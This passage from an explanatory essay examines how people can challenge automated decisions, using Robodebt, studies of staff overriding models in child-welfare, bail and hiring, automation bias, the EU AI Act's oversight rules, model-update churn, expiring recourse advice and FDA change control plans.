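Robodebt, which Australia introduced in 2015 to recover benefit overpayments, used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Officials took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those spent unemployed. The scheme treated the difference as a debt unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

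Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such cases, ruled several times that averaged income could not prove a debt. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that the department did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were public. The department cancelled the individual debts but kept using the method. It stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

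By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, which it had to repay. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a first settlement and another A$475 million in 2025. The repayments and settlements total more than A$1.3 billion.

Robodebt was also a dispute over the standard. An internal reviewer who only checked that the averaging was done correctly would have upheld the debt, because the error was in the rule. The tribunal could reject the rule, but each ruling bound the department only in that case. If the department had been required to publish such rulings, or apply them to everyone in the same position, the scheme might have been stopped more than two years earlier.

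### What appeals cost, and who uses them

Reviewing weak appeals leaves staff less time for strong ones. Suppose a review costs an agency $100. If half the appeals succeed, each corrected decision costs $200, a low price for restoring a month's benefit. If 1 in 50 succeeds, each correction costs $5,000. A fee would discourage weak appeals, but it would also discourage people who have a strong case and no money, and a wrong decision hurts them most. Sorting appeals by type is usually a better way to save time. A caseworker can enter a corrected number and rerun the model in minutes, which leaves more time for appeals that depend on new documents.

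Freiesleben and colleagues also mention drawbacks of giving claimants better evidence: the organisation must train several models that all meet the same fairness standards, what-if access may reveal trade secrets, and everyone who sends new information needs an answer. They reply that without this evidence the right to contest means little, and that an organisation unable to support it should perhaps not automate the decision. This reply is persuasive for benefits and loans. The extra training is also modest for a typical fraud or credit model, since the agency trains the models once per version and can use them for every claimant. What-if access to a fraud model is harder to defend, because a fraudster could use it to find a false claim that passes. Limiting people to corrections they can document would reduce that risk.

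Unequal ability to appeal is a more serious problem, because appeals can create unfairness that was not in the model's decisions. Suppose a model wrongly denies 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 30 per cent appeal, but only 5 per cent do in the second, whose members have less time or speak the language less well. If all the appeals succeed, 700 people in the first group and 950 in the second are left with a wrong decision. If the agency then retrains the model on the corrected records, those records will include corrections for 300 errors in the first group and only 50 in the second.

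### Review without waiting for an appeal

Random audits avoid this bias because they select cases regardless of who complains. They can also be much smaller than a full review. Auditing the 400 cases in the earlier example would cost $40,000 at $100 each, whereas reviewing all 90,000 denials without an appeal would cost $9 million. But an audit corrects only the decisions in its sample, so the agency has to act on the findings to correct the rest.

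Automatic review spares people from having to request one. In Medicare Advantage, a plan that upholds its own denial on appeal must automatically forward the case to an independent reviewer, but this helps only people who made the first appeal. An agency could go further and have a second caseworker review every refusal above a certain value, or every claim on which equally good models disagree. The benefit would depend on whether staff are willing to depart from the system's output. BEUC similarly wants organisations to explain significant automated decisions without being asked and, if they refuse an explanation, to give their reasons within a short deadline.

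Appeals correct the most errors when an agency treats a successful one as a sign of a wider fault. In the shift-work example, the model wrongly flagged 2,250 people. If a tenth of them appealed and all won, 225 decisions would be corrected. But after the first few successful appeals, the agency could search its records for every stopped claim with many short jobs and review them all. Michigan eventually reopened its old fraud findings this way, but finished only in 2017, about two years after it stopped making them by computer alone.

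## Do staff who can override a model make better decisions?

A caseworker who overrides the model can correct a mistake before anyone has to appeal, but can also reverse a correct output. In yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce the number of errors only if staff reverse more wrong outputs than right ones.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Staff reverse 40 of the errors and 60 of the correct outputs, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 120. These staff were not choosing at random. They reversed 40 per cent of the errors and under 7 per cent of the correct outputs, which makes them six times as likely to reverse an error. That still wasn't enough, because correct outputs outnumbered errors nine to one. If *e* is the model's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that staff reverse and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they reverse, overrides help when

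*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The ratio on the left has to exceed 9 when the model's error rate is 10 per cent, and 49 when it is 2 per cent. Staff whose overrides improved decisions made with an old model may therefore make decisions worse with a more accurate one, even if their own judgement is as good as before.

The formula weights all errors equally, but at the benefits agency a missed fraud counts as four times as bad as a wrong flag. Caseworkers who clear flagged claims therefore do more good than harm only if they clear more than four honest claimants for every fraud they let through. In the shift-work example, 98 of every 100 flagged shift workers are honest, so clearing all 100 would easily pass that test.

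### Three groups of staff

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer fault at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made.

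Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of those whose scores had been too low for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the calls it rated riskiest for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66 per cent of all marked calls and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake, though some of the latter may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

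De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records, which were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

Bail judges in a large American city did much worse. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and judges could override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

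It is hard to tell whether such overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases are assigned almost at random, so judges on the same shift see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the results of more lenient judges to infer how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. They then estimated the misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests) that the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. The comparison needs equal shares because a judge can reduce misconduct simply by detaining more people.

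On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as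 much as 12 percentage points, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

This comparison measures how well judges choose whom to release, but not how many people they should release. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from the first randomised trial of another pretrial score and suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge who overrides such a score to release more people could be right even if misconduct rises slightly. But overrides can also treat groups unequally. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

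Hiring managers had a similar record to the judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whom they liked, and they made an exception when they hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. The firms cared a great deal about how long workers stayed, because half left within 99 days.

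Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time. Introducing the test lengthened employment by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Where the firms also measured hourly output, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

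The study had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. However, some applicants whom managers had passed over for a red-rated one later got a job at the same firm, and they stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red-rated workers hired first. This makes it less likely that managers knew better.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two practical reasons to keep an override: the data may be wrong, or the case may have unusual features. The hotline staff were dealing with wrong data and had correct records to check it against. The judges and managers mostly disagreed with a tool that worked. Most of them used their extra information badly, so giving staff more information than the model has is not enough to make their overrides useful.

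### People, AI and the two together

Laboratory experiments can also measure how well the AI would do alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They report results in standard deviations of performance so that different tasks can be compared.

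On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so people's overrides lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI with it.

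Most of those experiments predate today's language models. The same researchers have since built a version of the analysis that covers only generative AI and that AI agents update as new studies appear. By late October 2026 it included 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

| Finding | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
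| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Explanations from the AI | No significant effect | Larger gains over people alone |
| Dividing the task between person and AI | Only three experiments, no significant effect | Better results on both comparisons |

The main result therefore still holds after the change of technology, but the findings on explanations and divided work do not. The result for explanations is hard to interpret because an explanation may help people spot errors, or it may just persuade them to follow the AI more often, which also raises their scores if the AI is the stronger of the two. Evidence that explanations help people catch errors would have to come from comparing people using the AI with whichever of the two performs better alone, but the reported link is only with gains over people alone.

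Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person recheck everything, because the person and the model each do the part they do best. At the benefits agency, the model could compare payroll records while caseworkers phoned employers about gaps. But these links come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them. The comparison with AI alone is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its models are probably well behind current ones. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more organisations will be in the same position as the people checking hotel reviews.

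### Deference, haste and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag and to act on wrong flags despite evidence against them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were, according to a study cited by Green (2021) in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

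The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is common in forecasting. Even a good forecasting model is often wrong, and people may stop trusting it after seeing it fail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. Telling staff to be more sceptical would make algorithm aversion worse.

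Blame can also influence overrides. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One likely reason is that judges who followed the recommendation would be blamed less if the defendant reoffended. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even when the underlying risk predictions did not.

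Checking also takes time. If a model is right 98 times in 100, a caseworker has to examine 50 cases on average to find one error, and may start approving cases without reading them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how clinicians who get too many warnings stop responding to the critical ones. Faster output adds to the load. When the number of code changes doubled at the software firm, people reviewed a smaller share of them.

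Over time, staff may lose the skill to recognise errors. The hotline workers had worked without a score before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. An agency could maintain this skill by having caseworkers decide some claims before they see the model's estimate. The agency could then also see how often the estimate changes their minds.

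Individuals have little reason to check a model's output on their own initiative. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that skipping the check can be sensible for each person but lowers the standard of knowledge that everyone relies on. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that organisations need to set aside time for checking instead of leaving it to each employee.

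### Rejecting an answer, or choosing when to ask

The simulation Collins and colleagues used to examine how often an AI should update also compares two ways for people to be selective about consulting it. In the first, people consult the AI only when they expect to learn more from it than from investigating themselves. This greatly reduced their reliance on the AI but left the population's long-run understanding unchanged. The AI learns only from people, so when more of them copy it, fewer make discoveries for it to pass on. Copying therefore spreads only until it is no more useful than investigating.

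In the second, people look at the AI's answer and can then reject it and investigate for themselves. This did raise the population's understanding, though by less when the world changed very fast. If *a* is the chance that the AI's answer is right and *b* the chance that a person's own investigation succeeds, the chance of ending up with the right answer is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

In the simulation, *b* is about 0.63 after allowing for the cost of investigating. A population without this option settles at 0.58. With *a* at 0.58, the formula gives 84 per cent.

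The formula assumes that people always recognise a wrong answer and never reject a right one, because a person fails only if both the AI and the investigation fail. If people rejected half the answers at random, their chance of success would be only about 60 per cent. The simulation therefore shows how valuable good overrides could be, but it can't show that people make them.

Collins and colleagues also tested what happens when relying on the AI weakens people's ability to investigate for themselves. Each use of the AI cut their later success rate by a tenth, so ten uses would lower it from about 63 to 22 per cent. The population ended up with a poorer understanding than when people kept this ability. It avoided most of this loss when people could also learn from each other, which had a higher cost than learning from the AI but did not weaken the ability.

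### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Green examined 41 policies and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some call for human discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, so the policies can do harm. An agency can adopt a system that nobody would trust to decide alone by promising that a person will check it. When the system goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame, even though they had little control over its design.

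Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be reliable in its own right.

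He does not propose full automation. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

The Allegheny fault is the strongest argument for letting staff override a model. No review before adoption could have caught database queries that failed later, and a fully automated hotline would have acted on every wrong score. Green acknowledges that staff there corrected many errors, but cites other work in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse. The bail study supports a narrower argument for overrides. Since some people improve on the algorithm, an organisation could measure individual results and give the most freedom to those whose overrides help. That requires many cases per person and outcomes that someone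 eventually observes. A court has both, but a small benefits office may not.

There is also a moral case for human judgement that doesn't depend on accuracy. People may regard a decision as more legitimate if a person considered their circumstances than if it was made by applying a rule. But if the person merely approves the model's output, claimants get neither better decisions nor real consideration. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues for designing institutions around distrust of them.

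### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that overseers are there to detect errors, discriminatory results and other outputs that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system.

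The Act also names automation bias and requires the system's provider to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this between the provider and the organisation using the system. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the organisation can decide how many cases each employee handles. Awareness may not achieve much, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

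The EU postponed human oversight, among other duties, to December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do, which is easier to check than whether their overrides are right. While the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for testing oversight. The benefits agency could do this at little cost by slipping 100 wrongly flagged and 100 correctly flagged old claims into caseworkers' queues. If caseworkers cleared about the same share of each group, their overrides would be no better than chance.

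## How do updates and fast rollout affect the ability to challenge outputs?

A caseworker who passes such a test has learned where one version of the model makes errors. The next version may make errors in other places, even if it is just as accurate overall.

Churn is the share of cases on which two versions give different answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that it can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two versions that are each 90 per cent accurate can therefore disagree on as many as 20 per cent of cases, if they never make the same mistake, or on none, if they make exactly the same mistakes. In the worst case, an agency with 10,000 claims a week would give 2,000 people a different answer after the update. Half of them would go from a right answer to a wrong one and half the other way, so accuracy would stay at 90 per cent. Churn can be high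 even when accuracy improves. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), an update raises accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent, and churn can be anything from 1 to 19 per cent.

Actual churn is usually well below the limit. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, retrained small neural networks on four datasets, including one on home-equity credit. Changing only the random numbers that training starts from altered 4.6 per cent of predictions on average, and resampling the training data altered 4.9 per cent. At the agency, 4.9 per cent would be about 490 claims a week, even if nothing in the world had changed. As *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out, churn that brings no gain in accuracy disrupts whatever an organisation has built around the old model. That includes its staff's knowledge of when to override the model.

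### A better model and worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how an update affects people who have learned an AI's weaknesses. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned a player 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead work out the answer themselves for no reward. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Players made money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

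After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players the update added no new errors, and their results improved. For others it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, until they learned the new pattern of errors.

This can happen because of how players are paid. A player who knows all of the old Marvin's errors accepts its answers for 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose the update leaves 15 errors, all on objects the player has learned to accept. With the same habits, the player now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. If the 15 errors are instead all on objects the player already checks, earnings stay at $3.20, then rise to $3.40 once the player notices that five more objects are safe to accept.

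The game was artificial, and players could not become experts at judging the objects. But they found out immediately whether each answer was right. Caseworkers may wait weeks to find out, so they would probably take longer to relearn a model's weaknesses after an update. An agency that retrains every few weeks might never give them enough time.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second model always ranked cases better, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. That increase in training data is much larger than in a routine retraining, so routine updates should have higher compatibility.

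### Limiting churn

The usual way to reduce churn is distillation, which trains the new version partly to imitate the old one's outputs. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) proves that this is equivalent to training for accuracy under a limit on churn. In codistillation, two copies train at the same time and imitate each other, so the result depends less on chance. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that codistillation cut the difference between retrained models' predictions on advertising data by 35 per cent, without increasing the computation needed to run them.

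Imitation also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the agency trained its new version to agree with the old one, the new version would go on flagging some honest shift workers. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by penalising only new errors. They train the new model to minimise

*L* + λ*D*

where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right. With λ at zero, this is normal training. Raising λ a little made the new model more compatible at almost no cost in accuracy, but a high level of compatibility did reduce accuracy. The agency would need recent labels to use this method, because by the labels from before the apps, the old model was often right to flag people with nine employers.

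*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user's experience. On average, the resulting trade-off ranged from about 6 per cent worse to 13 per cent better, depending on the variant, so personalization does not reliably improve it.

Another option is to keep both versions and combine their outputs. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, found that this reduced churn more than existing methods. They argue that a single model faces a conflict between staying consistent with its earlier answers and learning new ones. But people who want to contest a decision may find an answer that combines two models harder to understand.

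The agency could also find the unstable cases and send them to a caseworker. In tests on chemistry data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that training one extra copy of the model on resampled data was enough to rank predictions by how likely they were to flip. This worked better than ranking them by the original model's uncertainty. If the same holds for benefit claims, the agency could identify the least stable decisions with one extra training run.

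### Language models lose answers too

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of several small language models after fine-tuning each for the same task. Between 2 and 12 per cent of answers to multiple-choice and maths questions went from right to wrong. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on one language test, accuracy rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but about 10 per cent of the answers became wrong and a similar number became right.

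Echterhoff and colleagues then trained a small add-on for the new model. Wherever the model with the add-on predicted the wrong next word, training moved its predictions closer to the old version's, and elsewhere it moved them closer to the new version's. In the Llama example, this removed 40 per cent of the newly wrong answers and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. The gains were much smaller when the new version was far better than the old one, and in one such case accuracy on maths fell by 3 points. They also argue that when the new model can't correct a wrong answer, it should give the same wrong answer as the old version, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes.

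More recent models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296. Each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved, although the new versions were better on average.

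Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of lost answers. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while for code the shift in probabilities between versions was often more useful. They then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because this also gives up answers that the new model had improved. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, whose rates of lost answers may differ. An organisation can measure its own rate by running both versions on a few hundred of its past cases.

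### Advice that expires

Churn also affects people who accept a decision and try to do better next time. A lender might tell a rejected applicant to raise her credit score by 50 points. Such advice is called recourse, and following it can take months. If the lender retrains its model in the meantime, she may raise her score by 50 points and still be rejected.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) generated advice on how to reverse a model's decisions, trained a second model on newer or corrected data, and measured how much of the advice no longer worked. The share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the data, the model and the method of generating advice. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, 97 to 98 per cent of the advice from a logistic regression failed, compared with less than half a per cent from a model built of decision trees. Both kinds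 of model were at least 94 per cent accurate in both years, so accuracy did not indicate whether the advice would last.

Advice that demands less is more likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the cut-off. For a simple linear model, Rawal and colleagues derive the share that fails as

1 − e^(−ρδ)

where δ is how far the cut-off moves against applicants and 1/ρ is the average margin by which the advice clears it. If the advice leaves people 10 points above the cut-off on average and retraining raises the cut-off by 5 points, 39 per cent of the advice fails.

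A lender's advice on how to qualify for a loan can stop working even if the lender never retrains its model. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, keep the model fixed and let people's circumstances change. For example, an applicant may need a year to increase her income by the amount the lender suggested, while inflation raises her costs and keeps her below the cut-off. In their simulations, advice failed more often when such trends were stronger.

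Advice to rejected applicants can also stop working if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers and advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Applicants can fake this activity with automatic tools. If many do, the retrained model will stop rewarding the activity because it no longer indicates skill. In a test based on college admissions, acceptance among people who had followed advice to change an indicator like this fell by nearly 80 per cent after retraining. It didn't fall among people who had followed advice that improved their qualifications. König and colleagues set up the test so that changing the indicator was easier than becoming better qualified, which made the first kind of advice look attractive. Even so, they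 sensibly recommend that lenders suggest only changes that make people more likely to repay.

### Who should make the advice last?

Most researchers try to solve the problem by giving advice with a larger safety margin. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six such methods against eight kinds of model change. One method, designed for small changes to a model's parameters, kept 94 per cent of its advice valid under such changes on a medical dataset, but only 11 per cent after retraining from a new random start. On the credit data, the same method averaged about 95 per cent across all eight kinds of change. The most reliable method kept at least 99.4 per cent of its advice valid in every test, but its strictest setting required the largest changes from people.

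*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) shows that larger margins often burden minorities most. Advice is safest where the training data contain many successful people and few unsuccessful ones, and those people tend to belong to the majority. In hiring, for instance, safe advice may favour a formal degree over self-taught skills. Across dozens of datasets, when advice lasted longer, the effort required of rejected people generally differed more between groups.

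They propose that the lender share the burden. When it retrains, it can train several equally accurate models and use the one that honours the most past advice. If a piece of advice has probability *p* of working under a randomly chosen model, the chance that at least one of *k* models honours it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 50 per cent and three models, the formula gives 87.5 per cent. It applies to one person at a time, but the lender must choose a single model for everyone, and a model that suits one applicant may not suit another. In the experiments, choosing from ten models still raised the share of advice that worked without widening the gap between groups. The gain was greatest for advice that had worked about half the time, and some advice still failed.

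A simpler remedy is for the lender to put an expiry date on its advice. If applicants follow the advice before that date, the lender would assess them with the model version that produced it. The lender would have to keep that version and accept somewhat outdated decisions for a small group of people. It could make an exception where new evidence shows that a loan would harm the applicant.

### When the ruling comes after the model has gone

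A faster rollout also allows more wrong decisions to build up before the first appeal is decided. Suppose the benefits agency makes 2,000 decisions each working day, its new version gets 3 per cent of them wrong, and appeals take 60 working days. If the first person wronged appeals immediately, the new version will have made 3,600 wrong decisions before the first ruling if it handles all claims from the start, or 360 if it handles a tenth of them.

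The old version still makes the other nine tenths of the decisions. If it gets 4 per cent of them wrong, it adds 4,320 errors, bringing the total to 4,680, more than under the full rollout. The smaller rollout limits how many people a new, unexamined fault can reach, but it doesn't necessarily reduce wrong decisions overall. Faster appeals avoid this trade-off. If the agency decided the first few appeals against each new version within six days, a full rollout would also produce only 360 wrong decisions before the first ruling.

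Now suppose the agency shortens its checks and retrains every 14 working days. By the time of the ruling, it has released four newer versions since the one that made the decision. That version made 840 of the 3,600 errors, and the four later ones made the rest. The agency might tell the claimant that her complaint concerns a model it no longer uses. That may be true, and a quick update may have fixed the fault long before the ruling. But an update doesn't compensate her for the weeks she went without money, and nobody knows whether the later versions have the same fault unless somebody checks.

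If the agency retrains this often, it also can't wait for appeals before expanding a rollout. Four newer versions would be ready before a 60-day trial ended.

### Keeping a challenge alive

To check an old decision, the agency must be able to reproduce it. Freiesleben and colleagues define the actual decision as the result of comparing a threshold with a model's estimate, which is based on the data the organisation held at the time. The agency therefore has to keep the model version, those data, the threshold and the software that prepared the data. If it overwrites a claimant's record whenever new information arrives, it may be unable to reproduce the decision even with the right model.

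With these records, a reviewer can rerun the claim in four ways:

| Model version | Claimant's data | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As held at the time | Whether the records reproduce the decision |
| Original | Corrected | Whether an error in the data changed the outcome |
| Current | As held at the time | Whether later updates changed the answer |
| Current | Corrected | How the agency would treat the claim today |

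If the current version of the model gives a different answer from the version used for the original decision, that is a reason to review the case but doesn't settle it, just as when equally good models disagree. The agency also shouldn't reject an appeal just because the two versions agree.

Storing this material for a small fraud model costs little. At 5 kilobytes a claim, a year's 520,000 claims take up 2.6 gigabytes. But the records contain sensitive personal data, so the agency has to set a deletion date, which should fall after the last possible appeal.

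Rented language models are harder to preserve. If an agency takes 60 working days, or about 84 calendar days, to rule on an appeal, a developer that gives 60 days' notice could retire the model before the ruling. The agency can keep the instructions, documents and full output, which may be enough to show that a summary misstated a payslip. But it can't test how the retired model would have handled the correct payslip.

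Once a reviewer finds a fault, the agency should search for similar cases under every version. A ruling that covers only the original version would apply to at most 840 of the 3,600 people. The agency should search by the features of the claim rather than by risk score, because the same score can mean different things in different versions.

Developers may not build such records unless someone requires them. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about the government's ethics principles. One of those principles calls for a "timely process" for challenging AI systems. Contestability came up in 8 of the interviews, and reliability and safety in 19. The interviewees all worked for one research organisation, so the balance may differ among people who build benefits or credit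 systems.

### Learning from challenges

Successful appeals also give the agency labels for cases that its model got wrong. The right response depends on why the appeal succeeded. If a payroll database counted an employer twice, the agency should correct the database, because retraining on the corrected claim would leave the same error in other claimants' records. If the claimant won with evidence the model doesn't receive, such as an app's record of her shifts, the agency should consider adding that evidence as an input. If it retrains the model without that evidence, the model may learn to pass every claim that looks like hers, including fraudulent ones. If she won because the threshold was unfair, the agency has to change the threshold.

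Decisions that people don't appeal are the larger danger. If the agency records them all as correct, it trains the next version on many wrong labels. Frequent retraining makes this worse because the agency trains more versions before rulings arrive. In the timing example, the agency has made 3,360 wrong decisions by its fourth retraining, on day 56, and nobody has yet won an appeal. The agency should leave contested and unchecked decisions out of the training data until someone has established the right answer.

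The agency could partly correct for unequal appeal rates by giving more weight to corrections from groups that appeal less. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of wrongly denied people appealed in one group and 5 per cent in the other, which produced 300 and 50 corrections. Counting each correction as 1/0.30 cases in the first group and 1/0.05 in the second gives the true figure of 1,000 for each group. But the agency can learn the appeal rates among wrongly denied people only by checking some denials that nobody appealed. The method also assumes that wrongly denied people who appeal resemble those in their group who don't. People who appeal tend to have stronger cases, so weighting can get the number of errors right and still give the model too few examples of the less obvious ones.

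Overrides arrive within days and require nothing from claimants, but their quality depends on the staff who make them. Most of the bail judges made worse choices than the algorithm, and a model trained to copy their overrides would have learned their mistakes. Staff also see the model's estimate before they decide, so even their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was right. The agency would get better labels by giving a random sample of claims, including both those where staff overrode the estimate and those where they accepted it, to a second caseworker who can't see the estimate or the first decision.

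## What do regulators require when a model changes?

A regulator approves one version of an AI system. Requiring fresh approval for every update gives the maker a reason to leave the old version in use as it becomes outdated, but if updates need no approval, the approved version may soon be one that nobody uses. This is a practical problem in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers generally lock such devices once they are on the market.

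### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so the maker can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, which the August 2025 reissue keeps. The first lists the changes, the second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks set beforehand, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

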